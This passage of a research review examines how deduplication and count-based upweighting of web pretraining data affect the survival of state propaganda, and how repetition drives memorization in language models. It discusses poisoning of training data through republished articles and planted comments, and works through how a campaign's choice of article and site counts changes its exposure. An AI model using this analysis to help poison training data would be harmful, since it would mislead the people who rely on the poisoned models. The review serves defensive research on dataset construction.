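Deduplication software usually keeps one document from each cluster, and none of the common rules favours the original. Ettinger and colleagues keep an arbitrary copy of identical documents and the latest capture of near-duplicates. *Wieszcz-XIX* keeps the longest document. According to *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a dataset of European Portuguese, the DataTrove toolkit picks one at random by default.

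If a cluster contains one original and nineteen republished copies, keeping one page at random preserves a republished copy 95% of the time. Keeping the longest page favours whichever site surrounds the story with the most other text. Keeping the latest capture favours sites that are still online, and a propaganda network may outlast the local newspaper it copied.

The web address of a surviving page therefore does not reliably show where its text came from. Waight and colleagues, who used web addresses to count Wikipedia articles in CulturaX, point out that this method can miss an article when deduplication kept another website's copy. The same could happen to a government press release that newspapers reprinted.

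### Chinese state media in CulturaX

Waight and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of state media surviving deduplication. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX for text from 423,134 newspaper articles that an earlier study had traced to government scripts, and from 198,693 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

CulturaX had already been through two kinds of deduplication. Nguyen and colleagues used MinHash with runs of five words or tokens and a Jaccard threshold of 0.8, then removed documents that shared a web address with another document. In Chinese, MinHash reduced 258.4 million documents to 222.4 million, and removing shared addresses left 218.6 million. Waight and colleagues used a smaller set of 189.5 million.

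About 3.1 million of these documents, or 1.64%, overlapped with at least one state-coordinated article. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.3% to 24%, with the highest rate for plenums of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Documents about football or the weather overlapped at about the overall rate.

To check the matching rule, two research assistants read a sample of document pairs and judged whether one text was copied from the other or both were copied from a third. Among pairs just above the cut-off, with a cosine similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant found copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%. Copying was more common among pairs with higher similarity. Some of the 3.1 million matches are therefore probably coincidental, but too few to change the overall findings.

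On this subject, 24% of the documents share substantial wording with the state's own texts. A matching document is not necessarily propaganda, because a foreign newspaper article or a critical essay can also match if it quotes enough of a plenum's communiqué.

Waight and colleagues also compared the matches with Wikipedia. The 3.1 million matching documents are about 41 times as many as CulturaX contains from Chinese Wikipedia's domain. This ratio exaggerates the difference because it compares copied text from anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. When they searched for the text of 745,640 Wikipedia articles in the same way, 0.13% of CulturaX matched. The match rate for state-coordinated text is about 12 times as high, with a reference collection of roughly similar size.

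#### Where the matches come from

State wording has evidently spread far beyond government-run sites. Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a known government or news website, compared with 7.6% of all Chinese documents in CulturaX. The ten most common domains include the State Council's website, the news agency Xinhua, a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Together, these ten account for less than 1% of the matches.

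The 12.2% figure is probably too low. Waight and colleagues used a list of 3,383 Chinese news websites, which cannot be complete. Deduplication may also have removed some government pages and kept companies' copies of them, which would make state text look more widely scattered than it was on the live web. This second problem is probably small, since most of the matches were not near-duplicates.

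#### Why deduplication left them

Most of the matched documents share only some passages with a state-coordinated article. Many are pages that combine several unrelated texts. When the assistants compared the subjects of each pair, their most common answer at every level of similarity was "no central focus". The combined pages stay below the threshold for the same reason as the two longer pages that shared one story in the earlier example.

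Waight and colleagues think the more common cause is the spread of standard official phrases across the Chinese internet, rather than the reprinting of scripted articles. A local official who describes a meeting in approved language produces a new document that repeats existing phrases. Neither MinHash nor the address check would remove it.

Splitting the data does not seem to be the explanation. Nguyen and colleagues describe running MinHash on each language's dataset, without mentioning shards.

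The address check may have missed repeat captures of the same page among about 48 million of the 189.5 million documents, which come from two older collections with missing or faulty web addresses. The match rate also varied by source and was highest, at 2.1%, in text from mC4, whose makers had already removed identical documents before Nguyen and colleagues started work. Exact deduplication evidently did not keep this kind of text out, although the sources differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison.

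#### What the 1.64% leaves open

The study counts state-coordinated text only in the documents that remained after deduplication. Nobody has counted it in the original 258.4 million Chinese documents. MinHash removed 14% of those documents, but it may have removed a far larger share of the state-coordinated pages if they were more repetitive than the rest. The 1.64% figure therefore shows that a great deal of state text survives deduplication, but it doesn't show how much was removed.

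Waight and colleagues do not report how many of the 3.1 million matches are copies of one another. The two reference collections contain about 622,000 articles, so there are on average about five matching documents per article. The matches are surely distributed unevenly. Some articles may have none, while a stock phrase from a party congress may account for thousands. Because several newspapers often print the same script, the reference collections may also contain repeated text, which would raise the number of surviving documents per distinct text.

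### Russian and Chinese pages in Common Crawl

DFRLab looked at an earlier stage, the Common Crawl archive from which developers build their datasets. The archive contained 37 English-language pages from the Pravda network in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab suggests that Common Crawl's software had begun to rate the domain as more valuable. The pages are still a tiny part of the archive, but a count from 2024 would have included almost none of them.

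DFRLab also tested whether a model had learned such text. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. DFRLab gave the model the opening of an article and let it continue. If the continuation closely matches the original, the model has very probably trained on that text. Most Pravda articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023, so DFRLab could not properly test the network's articles this way and turned to older material.

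One test used an RT article from January 2023 that repeated a false Kremlin claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model reproduced it almost word for word, and DFRLab says the frequent archiving is the likely reason.

That may be right, but one article is not enough to establish it. DFRLab did not report a comparison with similar RT articles that Common Crawl had archived only once. Meta also deduplicates its data, and *LSHBloom* (2024) lists Llama 3 among the models whose developers used MinHash. Deduplication should have removed some of the seventeen nearly identical captures, depending on how Meta divided the data. The model may have trained on several captures that survived deduplication, on copies from other websites, or on a single copy more than once, and we cannot tell which from its output.

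DFRLab got a different result for Doppelgänger, another long-running Russian operation. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from the operation's site Reliable Russian News during 2023, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce its articles. Meta's filters may have removed the site. Each article may also have appeared in fewer copies, and 10,000 pages captured once each repeat any particular wording much less than 17 captures of one article.

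The model also reproduced non-Russian material. It completed the CGTN press release about the Iraq War documentary almost verbatim, and it reproduced telephone numbers and web addresses from commercial releases that the Glassbridge companies had distributed. Press releases are meant to appear on many sites, often under different headers and footers, so they are good candidates for surviving deduplication as near-duplicates. However, DFRLab did not count their copies.

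#### Why an archived page may never reach a model

A page in Common Crawl's archive can drop out at any later step, from filtering to the final mix. Only about one in eighty of the web documents collected for Olmo 3 reached training. A particular page's odds can be much better or worse, since a fluent news article passes filters more easily than a page of product codes.

A model's failure to reproduce a text does not prove that the text was absent from its training data. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-J, an older open model, can reproduce about 1% of its training data. Llama could have been trained on Doppelgänger's articles without being able to reproduce them. Text can also reach a model through sources other than Common Crawl, such as a company's own crawler. The 40,000 Pravda pages are evidence of an opportunity to influence models. A stronger claim requires either the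 training data itself or a successful test of the model.

### Comments on other people's pages

Document-level deduplication has the most trouble catching short texts copied across pages that otherwise have nothing in common. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a planted reader comment would get from a web page into a training set. The researchers replaced existing comments with test text in stored pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot, so they posted nothing on real websites.

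Their estimate multiplies three probabilities: that a crawled page has comments, that the comments remain after text extraction, and that the page then passes three filters from the Olmo 3 pipeline.

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment remains after text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
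| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

The filters evaluate the whole page, and a comment is a small part of it. Pages with the test comments passed all three filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues consider the difference insignificant.

Adding document-level deduplication did not change survival. The paper does not explain why, but the short length of the test comments may be the reason. They averaged 37.5 words, too few to make two unrelated articles look alike. Even if a comment were repeated across a thousand pages, no pair of those pages would come near the similarity threshold.

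Passage-level deduplication could in principle find the repeated words, but Graf and colleagues did not test it. Olmo 3's version would probably miss them because its minimum is 500 bytes, and 37.5 English words are only about 230. A lower minimum would catch more comments, but also many ordinary phrases and quotations.

The sample may also have contributed to the result, because Graf and colleagues took 181,857 pages from a small part of one snapshot, where few pages would have a near-duplicate. In a full dataset, deduplication would merge repeated captures of the same page and so remove some copies of its comments. It would still leave one copy of each distinct page, and keeping the latest capture would tend to select the version with the most comments.

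The 0.13% is the share of all crawled pages that would contain a planted comment if someone had posted one wherever comments appear. It does not measure existing propaganda. Many sites require an account or block automated posts, and Graf and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overestimate how many pages outsiders can post on. They compare the figure with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Olmo 3's data. The comparison is loose because the 0.13% is a share of pages before filtering, while the 0.067% is a share of documents after it.

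Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training, but stray comments can survive the rewriting. Graf and colleagues tried this on 300 pages with a planted claim that one company or product was better than another, and the claim survived in 65.3% of the rewritten pages. Rewriting can also give each copy different wording, which makes later deduplication by wording less effective.

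Leaving comments out during text extraction is more direct. Graf and colleagues recommend treating comments separately from a page's main text, and Burchell and colleagues already set their extraction software to exclude them. Excluding comments should remove most planted ones before deduplication begins, but it would also remove genuine discussion.

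## Using the number of duplicates as a sign of quality

The second premise is that developers remove the copies they recognize and don't later use the number of copies as a weight. Some developers deliberately do use it. They keep one document from each MinHash cluster, record the cluster's original size, and repeat the kept document in training according to that size. This is *count-based upweighting*, or "rehydration" in FineWeb2. Deduplication lowers *k*, the number of pages that remain, and the count then raises *w*, the number of times the model trains on each of them.

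### Why anyone would put copies back

The idea grew out of Hugging Face's finding that removing duplicates across all snapshots of FineWeb barely helped. Tang, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) deduplicated 99 Common Crawl snapshots together in *TxT360* but stored the number of copies with each document. The developer hunterhector explains in *add eval results*, an update to the project's web page, that people repost articles they like and crawlers return to pages that last, so a high count can be an indirect sign of quality. But it can also mean that a page is a template that appears on millions of sites.

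In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) tested whether widely copied documents are better. They drew 138 billion tokens in four ways from DCLM-Baseline, which still contains many duplicates, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection.

| Training text | Average score on 22 tasks | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole groups of duplicates, with all their copies | 34.1 | 25.1 |
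| One copy of every document, then a random sample | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| A random sample of the dataset as it was | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| One copy of each document that had at least 7 | 45.8 | 40.0 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25. The random sample of the original dataset contained few repeats because it was so small, but documents with many copies were more likely to be included. This was apparently enough for it to beat the deduplicated sample. Keeping only documents with at least seven copies did about as well, even though it discards over 96% of documents. Training on the copies themselves did worst. The number of copies therefore helped to identify good documents, but repeating those documents heavily in training hurt performance.

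### How copies become repetitions

TxT360's rule uses a few fixed levels:

| Copies found | Times the kept document appears in training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 5 | 3 |
| 6 to 100 | 5 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 8 |
| Over 1,000 | 10 |

The developers chose these numbers by judgement, after some small experiments. The rule expands about 5 trillion tokens into more than 15 trillion.

*K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 12 trillion tokens using the same sampling weights. In its published data mix, web documents with at least one duplicate, including versions with added questions and answers, make up about 49% of the total, compared with 24% for web documents without duplicates. Clusters of more than 1,000 copies account for less than 0.01%, so nearly all the extra repetition goes to documents with moderate numbers of copies.

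A count of copies does not show whether many websites carried a text or a crawler visited one website many times. The example on TxT360's dataset page is a 2017 blog post about the fifth anniversary of LG's OLED televisions, with 166 copies across 57 snapshots. Under the rule, a model would train on it eight times. The RT article about American laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl archived at least 17 times in 2023, would get a weight of 5 even if no other site had republished it, provided the software recognized the captures as duplicates.

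*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2025) criticizes TxT360's weights for using fixed levels, which do not carry over from one language to another because smaller datasets have smaller clusters of duplicates. It also finds that the most heavily copied documents, which TxT360 repeats the most, are generally worse than average.

Their alternative uses the ordinary quality filters as a guide. For each cluster size, they calculate the share of documents that the filters reject. In most of the languages they checked, this share is high for documents with no duplicates, falls as the number of copies rises, and climbs again for the largest clusters. The size with the lowest rejection rate gets a weight of 10, and every size with an above-average rate gets a weight of 1. They interpolate between those points. If the interpolation is linear, *R* is the overall rejection rate, *r*(*s*) the rate for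 cluster size *s*, and *r*_min the lowest rate, then a size with a below-average rate gets

*w*(*s*) = 1 + 9 × (*R* − *r*(*s*)) / (*R* − *r*_min)

Under this rule, a document's weight depends on how other documents with the same number of copies fared. A state-media article with twenty copies therefore gets the same weight as any other article with twenty copies that survives the filters.

In *xGen-small Technical Report*, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) treat the number of duplicates as one sign of quality among several. They measure how long a document lasted by the number of snapshots it appears in, and how widely it spread by the number of domains that carry it. They also keep several variants from each cluster, so that upweighting a document can add different wordings of it instead of repeating one text.

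Counting domains would correct for repeated crawling, but the result depends on the definition of a domain. Most of the Pravda network would count as one publisher by registered domain but as dozens by hostname, because it uses subdomains.

Nijkamp and colleagues upweight documents separately for each signal and then merge the results, which prevents any one signal from dominating the dataset but may also let a document gain weight from its number of copies alone. In their best-scoring selection, Fang and colleagues instead ranked each document by the worse of two ranks, one for its number of copies and one from a quality classifier. That rule keeps a badly written page from rising just because it has many copies, but well-written propaganda with many copies can still rank high.

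### A narrative in 1,080 copies

Suppose a government's writers produce twelve different articles to spread a false claim, and each article appears on 90 websites with small changes, for a total of 1,080 pages. Forty independent writers each publish one article saying the claim is false, and nobody republishes those articles. Assume that the software finds every near-duplicate it compares and that all the pages pass the other filters.

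| Treatment of the data | Exposures to the narrative | Exposures to the contradictions | Narrative's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 1,080 | 40 | 96% |
| Separate deduplication in 32 random shards | about 362 | 40 | 90% |
| Full deduplication | 12 | 40 | 23% |
| Full deduplication, then TxT360's weights | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| One copy of each document that had at least 7 | 12 | 0 | 100% |

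Full deduplication turns the narrative from a 27-to-1 majority into a minority. Under TxT360's weights, each of the twelve remaining articles appears five times, which makes the narrative a majority again, but only by 1.5 to 1.

The row for shards shows that a developer can give weight to copies without having a rule for it. Nijkamp and colleagues object to this kind of hidden weighting. They argue that leaving duplicates in the data amounts to a sampling decision made during preprocessing, where researchers can't easily measure its effect. In this example, sharding favours the narrative much more than TxT360's open rule does.

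The last row applies one of Fang and colleagues' experimental selections, which nobody has proposed as a complete recipe for training data. It repeats no documents but favours the narrative most, because it requires at least seven copies and so excludes all forty contradictions. Using the number of copies to select documents can therefore do more damage than using it to decide how often to repeat them.

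Under FineWeb2's rule, the outcome depends on the language and on how often the filters reject documents with 90 copies. The forty single articles would usually have a weight of 1, so the narrative outnumbers them once its weight exceeds 40/12, or about 3.3. Suppose the filters reject 40% of all documents, 30% of those with 90 copies and 20% of those at the best cluster size. The formula then gives the narrative a weight of 5.5, and the ratio of narrative to single articles becomes 66 to 40. If the filters reject documents with 90 copies more often than average, the weight stays at 1 and the ratio at 12 to 40.

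The number of articles the government writes matters more than the number of sites it uses. Here are four ways to spread the same 1,080 pages:

| How the pages divide | Exposures after full deduplication | Exposures with TxT360's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 article on 1,080 sites | 1 | 10 |
| 12 articles on 90 sites each | 12 | 60 |
| 216 articles on 5 sites each | 216 | 648 |
| 540 articles on 2 sites each | 540 | 1,620 |

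In the last row, the weights give the narrative more exposures than it had before deduplication, because the rule repeats a document three times if it had two copies. Writing 540 distinct articles used to be expensive, but a language model can now do it cheaply, and wording-based detection caught none of the rewrites that Metales and colleagues tested.

### Copies as independent endorsements

Count-based upweighting treats each copy as a small endorsement by someone who read the text and thought it worth republishing. Suppose an editor is twice as likely to republish a good article as a poor one. If five editors independently republish an article, the odds that it is good rise by a factor of 2^5, or 32. If one person owns all five sites, the copies reflect a single decision, and the odds rise by a factor of 2 at most. If that owner chooses articles for their message, regardless of quality,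 the five copies are no evidence of quality.

The twenty Pravda pages about the supposed phone call came from a single network, yet a rule based only on the number of copies scores them as highly as an agency report that twenty newspapers each chose to print.

Even independent copies can be better evidence that a story is lively and well written than that it is true, because an editor may repost it for those qualities without checking the facts. This is less of a problem for developers, who mostly want text that makes a model more capable. But a duplicate count that works well for their purpose can still give a false story extra weight.

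The assumption probably holds for much of the web, since most copying is unrelated to state campaigns. Honestly republished text also gains exposures. If a news agency had written one of the forty contradictions and 90 papers had printed it, TxT360's weights would raise that article to five exposures, and the ratio would be 60 to 44. The weights favour whichever side gets its text republished, and a coordinated campaign can arrange for its own text to be republished.

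### Agreement between datasets

Alrashed and Orabona instead treat passing more than one team's filters as a sign of quality. They combine web datasets built by different teams and keep only documents that appear in at least two of them. Extra copies within one dataset do not count, so a story cannot qualify simply by appearing many times in the same dataset.

They trained models with 1.46 billion parameters on the results. In Arabic, models trained on the matched documents scored 4.5% higher than those trained on the best single dataset, and in Turkish 5.5% higher. In Hindi they scored 8.1% higher, but models trained on the full deduplicated mixture did slightly better, so agreement between datasets added nothing there.

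Datasets that contain the same document did not always select it independently. C4 and CulturaX share more than 9 billion tokens of Arabic, and Alrashed and Orabona describe such overlaps as the judgement of two independent teams. But Nguyen and colleagues built CulturaX partly from the multilingual version of C4. Documents that went from one into the other passed some additional filters, which is weaker evidence of quality than if a second team had found them separately. Most of the other datasets also start from Common Crawl.

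Mass republication can still help a text collect votes, because only one copy has to survive in each dataset. Suppose two datasets each contain any given page with a probability of 5%, independently of each other. A text on only one page then has a 0.25% chance of appearing in both. A text on 90 pages has a 1 − 0.95^90, or 99%, chance of appearing in each dataset and a 98% chance of appearing in both. Shared snapshots make the real gap smaller, since a page in one dataset is more likely to be in the other, but the forty uncopied contradictions would again be at a disadvantage.

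### Caps, filters and measured gains

Developers know that very high duplicate counts are suspicious. The AI company Zyphra examined duplicates in several datasets and found that large clusters usually contain material such as repeated advertisements and licence templates. *K2-V2* likewise reports that clusters of 1,000 or more documents are mostly disclaimers and terms and conditions. In *Fine PT-PT Web*, weights rise with cluster size but are capped for very large clusters. FineWeb2 usually gives the largest clusters a weight of 1.

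These limits deal with boilerplate, and they would also restrain a campaign that put one text on thousands of pages. They do much less about smaller campaigns. The phone call story appeared on about twenty pages in eleven languages, and each article in the worked example has 90 copies, which is far too few for a cluster to look like a licence template. A campaign that reached a cap could write more versions of its text.

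A different weakness of filter-based weights is that FineWeb2's filters do not check whether a claim is true. State media employ professional writers, so their articles should pass these filters easily.

The strongest argument for putting copies back, or rehydration, is that it seems to produce better models. Penedo and colleagues trained a separate model for each of nine languages and found that rehydration generally improved scores, even in languages where deduplication alone had little effect.

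The results for TxT360 are more mixed. According to hunterhector, its upweighted web text consistently outperformed FineWeb, especially on MMLU and on a test of factual questions. But FineWeb did better in the project's own figures for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. After 130,000 training steps, the model trained on FineWeb, which keeps copies from different snapshots, scored 75.7%, compared with 72.0% and 72.6% for two versions of TxT360 with upweighting and 70.3% for deduplicated text without it. In a reply to hankcs in *Comparison with DCLM-baseline*, a TxT360 developer also reported that an 8-billion-parameter model scored about 36 on MMLU after training on DCLM-Baseline and close to random after training on TxT360.

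None of these projects tested its rule on propaganda. Their benchmarks would hardly detect the effect of propaganda, because a model can learn a false story about one phone call and still answer exam questions as well as before. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks do not measure bias, and Fang and colleagues warn that resampling can amplify bias.

A partial check would not require training a model. Tang and colleagues published TxT360 in folders sorted by number of duplicates. Researchers could search each folder for known state-media articles in English and multiply the number of matches by the rule's weights. They would then know whether the rule gives such articles more or less repetition than the average web page.

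## Repetition and the memorizing of wording

The third premise is that the number of copies determines a text's effect on the model. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for wording, where it largely holds. The more often a text appears in the training data, the more likely a model is to reproduce it. This effect is narrower than influence on what the model says about a subject, since a model could reproduce a ministry's statement when given its first line and still contradict it when asked about the subject.

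### How to tell that a model has memorized a text

The most direct test of memorization is to let a model write without a prompt and then search its training data for long matches. This measures how much training text the model reproduces unprompted, but it misses text that the model reproduces only when prompted.

A prefix-completion test gives the model the start of a passage as a cue for the rest. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string *s* extractable with *k* tokens of context if two conditions hold. The training data must contain a passage *p* of *k* tokens followed directly by *s*, and the model must produce exactly *s* after *p* when it always picks the most likely next token. DFRLab's test of Llama with the RT article was a looser version of this.

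Membership inference tests whether a text was in the training data without requiring the model to recite it. Researchers score texts by the probability the model assigns them, then check whether the scores separate training texts from other texts. They usually report the AUC, which is the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

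All three tests need a comparison, because a capable model can guess predictable text that it has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 that were too recent to be in it. The model correctly continued 7.5% of the training passages for 10 tokens, but also about 1.8% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization could be guesswork. Over 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and at most 0.04%. A long match is therefore good evidence that the model trained on the wording, but not that it trained on any particular website's copy.

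A model can also memorize text that it almost never reproduces. Cooper and colleagues found that, for 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, Llama 3.1 70B gave the wording a higher probability than it gave any comparable passage in a newer book by the same author. Yet the model would reliably reproduce only 12.3% of the novel word for word within 100,000 attempts.

### The experiments of 2021 and 2022

The usual evidence for deduplication comes from three models with 1.5 billion parameters that Lee and colleagues trained on versions of C4. One model used C4 as published, one used it without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated 50-token passages. Each then wrote 100,000 texts without a prompt. The researchers counted the share of tokens that belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data:

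| Training data | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| C4 as published | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplication cut copying by a factor of 10 to 14 after one pass over the training data, and by a factor of 6 to 9 after two. The effect may have shrunk because a second pass repeats every document, including those that deduplication had reduced to one copy.

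Prompting with training text led to more copying. When Lee and colleagues supplied the first 32 tokens of a duplicated training text, the model trained on the original C4 closely reproduced the rest over 40% of the time. The two models trained on deduplicated C4 did so much less often, but they still copied duplicated texts more than unique ones, probably because deduplication had missed some copies.

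In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) measured how recitation depends on the number of copies. They generated text from several models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and searched it for 100-character sequences from the training data. A sequence with ten copies came out about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one, so recitation grew roughly with the cube of the number of copies over that range. Membership inference also worked better on duplicated text, with an AUC that reached 0.90 for heavily duplicated sequences and was close to 0.5 for those that appeared once.

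They also drew a million samples each from two of the C4 models. The one trained on the original data produced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training set, and the one trained without repeated passages produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

Memorization grows differently with repetition when models are prompted with training text. Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models, on training sequences that occurred between 2 and 900 times. The share of sequences that a model correctly continued for 50 tokens grew with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 added about as much as going from 90 to 900. Larger models and longer prompts also increased the share. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the test sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

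The two curves are compatible because one tracks unprompted recitation, which can grow a thousandfold and still be rare, while the other tracks the share of sequences completed, which can't exceed 100%. The cubic curve supports deduplication more strongly than the logarithmic one, because the first exposures have little effect and later ones have much more. On the logarithmic curve, a modest number of leftover copies already accounts for much of the effect.

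Carlini and colleagues also prompted the C4 models and found that deduplication helped only with less-repeated sequences. Among sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, it cut the share that the models completed from 3.6% to 1.2%. The benefit disappeared above roughly 100 copies, and even after deduplication the models were most likely to reproduce sequences with at least 408 copies. The researchers suspect that deduplication missed near-copies. If so, it was least effective for the most widely copied texts, which matter most for a defence against mass republication.

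### Copies assigned at random

These studies relied on duplicates that were already in the training data. Widely copied text often consists of templates and licences, which are also easier to predict. In another family of models that Carlini and colleagues tested, sequences with 138 to 158 copies were memorized more than those with 159 to 196, because most sequences in the first group were largely blank space. A workshop paper, *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), still identifies repetition as one of the clearest predictors of memorization, but lists predictability, near-duplicates and the available context among the factors that make its effect hard to isolate.

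Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided the problem by choosing the number of copies at random. They inserted book passages, news-like Wikipedia passages, invented biographies and test questions into ordinary web text, mostly 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times each. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Memorization rose with the number of copies, and the larger models memorized text after fewer copies.

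The same number of copies had a weaker effect in the 500-billion-token runs than in the 100-billion-token runs, so the amount of other text also mattered. If only the proportion mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 944 in the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining. The real figure is probably lower for a large model, since larger models memorize more readily, but a few dozen copies of an article are a much smaller share of a modern dataset than of the datasets in the early experiments.

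The number of copies at which memorization begins depends on how it is measured. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised the passage's probability, but exact completion showed no difference until there were sixteen. Accuracy on some of the test questions improved after a single copy.

Memorization also depended on when the model saw the texts. When Wei and colleagues inserted them only in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorized them. When they put all the copies in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they spread the copies out. A republished article may therefore have more effect if it also appears in a late training stage such as Olmo 3's.

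### Near-copies

Republished stories often differ slightly from one site to the next. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, asked how much an altered copy helps a model memorize the original. They generated artificial passages of 100 tokens and inserted half of them into 100 public-domain books. Each inserted passage appeared once in its original form and nine times with changes. They then trained existing models further on these books and used membership inference to measure how well the models had memorized the originals.

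They then repeated the training with different numbers of exact copies to find how many would produce the same score. This gives the *exact duplicate equivalent*, ρ, of each altered copy. If nine altered copies produce the same score as six exact ones, ρ is about 0.67.

| Altered copy | ρ |
|---|---|
| 10% of tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50% of tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.13–0.19 |
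| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

The first two rows cover four models from different developers, and the paraphrase results come from one of them, GPT-Neo 1.3B. Copies with even smaller changes reached about 0.8. Shilov and colleagues call this *mosaic memory* because the model pieces a passage together from overlapping versions. A count of identical copies therefore understates how much a republished text has been reinforced.

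Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Replacing 10 of the 100 tokens with random ones, which often made nonsense of the sentence, lowered ρ only from 0.65 to 0.54. With 15 random replacements, ρ was still 0.43, higher than for any of the paraphrases. Paraphrases that kept more of the original four-token sequences had higher ρ, so much of their effect probably came from the wording they kept.

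The balance might be different in a large model trained from scratch. All the models tested had fewer than 3 billion parameters and were trained on the passages in a short extra round of 8.8 million tokens. Shilov and colleagues say both choices may have affected how much meaning mattered. The earlier finding that more capable models respond more similarly to a text and its translation gives some reason to expect a difference.

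A model can also learn facts from paraphrases when ρ is low, because ρ concerns only the wording of the original. Wei and colleagues trained some models on exact copies of the invented biographies and others on varied paraphrases. At high numbers of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better than the one trained on exact copies at supplying personal details when given only a name. Rewriting a story many times may therefore weaken a model's memory of any one version while strengthening its memory of the facts the versions share.

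### Near-copies in a deduplicated dataset

To see how common near-copies are, Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a public dataset of 627 billion tokens. Its makers had removed documents with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8, which cut the data by about half. More than 700,000 sequences still occurred at least 1,000 times each.

The researchers took 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each, scanned 5% of the dataset for similar ones and scaled up the results. On average, a sequence had another 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits of the original. At a ρ of 0.6, the lowest value they report for that range, those near-copies would count as much as 2,400 exact copies, compared with the 1,000 or so actual ones. One source of near-copies is Wikipedia's articles on French communes, which follow a template and differ mainly in the name and a few details.

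Removing repeated passages of 50 tokens would eliminate most of the closest copies, but an average of 2,500 copies within 20 edits of each target sequence would remain. Shilov and colleagues estimated this by comparing each near-copy only with its target sequence. Deduplicating the whole dataset might remove more, because near-copies could also match other text. The researchers deliberately chose heavily repeated text, so the figures show that this kind of deduplication misses near-copies, but not how many an ordinary news article has.

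### What exact repeats cost the developer

A second reason for developers to remove copies is that repetition can make the whole model worse. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on deduplicated educational web text. In each run with repeats, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once and 10% from a smaller pool of repeated documents. They varied the size of the pool and the number of repeats while keeping the total amount of training constant.

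The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. The largest model was harmed most by a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated roughly 155 times. Tiny pools repeated thousands of times and large pools repeated a few times usually did less harm. The researchers found a similar peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated data points. They suggest that the harm comes from a pool that is repeated enough to distort what the model learns but is too large to memorize without using much of the model's capacity.

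At the worst settings, the error on new text was typically about 3% higher than without repeats. That sounds small, but reducing the error takes a lot of computing power. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore expressed the loss as

1 − *C*\*(*L*) / *C*

where *C* is the compute actually used, *L* is the resulting error, and *C*\*(*L*) is the compute that a run without repeats would need to reach the same error. The loss was 19% for the smallest model and 33% for the largest, which means that a third of the largest model's training compute was effectively wasted. They fitted the conversion curve to only six runs and treat the percentages as estimates.

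In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues found that an intermediate number of repeats does the most damage. They measured the damage as a loss of effective model size and trained all models on the same amount of data, which was too little for the larger models and too much for the smaller ones. Chudnovsky and colleagues later scaled the data with model size and found the same peak in damage, so the mismatch between data and model size does not explain it.

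They also found that larger models reach the peak at fewer repeats. Their formula would put the worst number of repeats at about eight for a model with 7 billion parameters, some twenty times larger than any they trained. They warn against using the formula for exact predictions at much larger scales.

This drawback gives developers a reason to reduce repetition overall, but it won't help them detect a propaganda campaign. If the 1,080 pages in the earlier example had 800 tokens each, they would make up about one seven-millionth of Olmo 3's pretraining data, whereas the repeated pool in the experiments made up a tenth of the training data.

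### Which republished texts a model is likely to memorize

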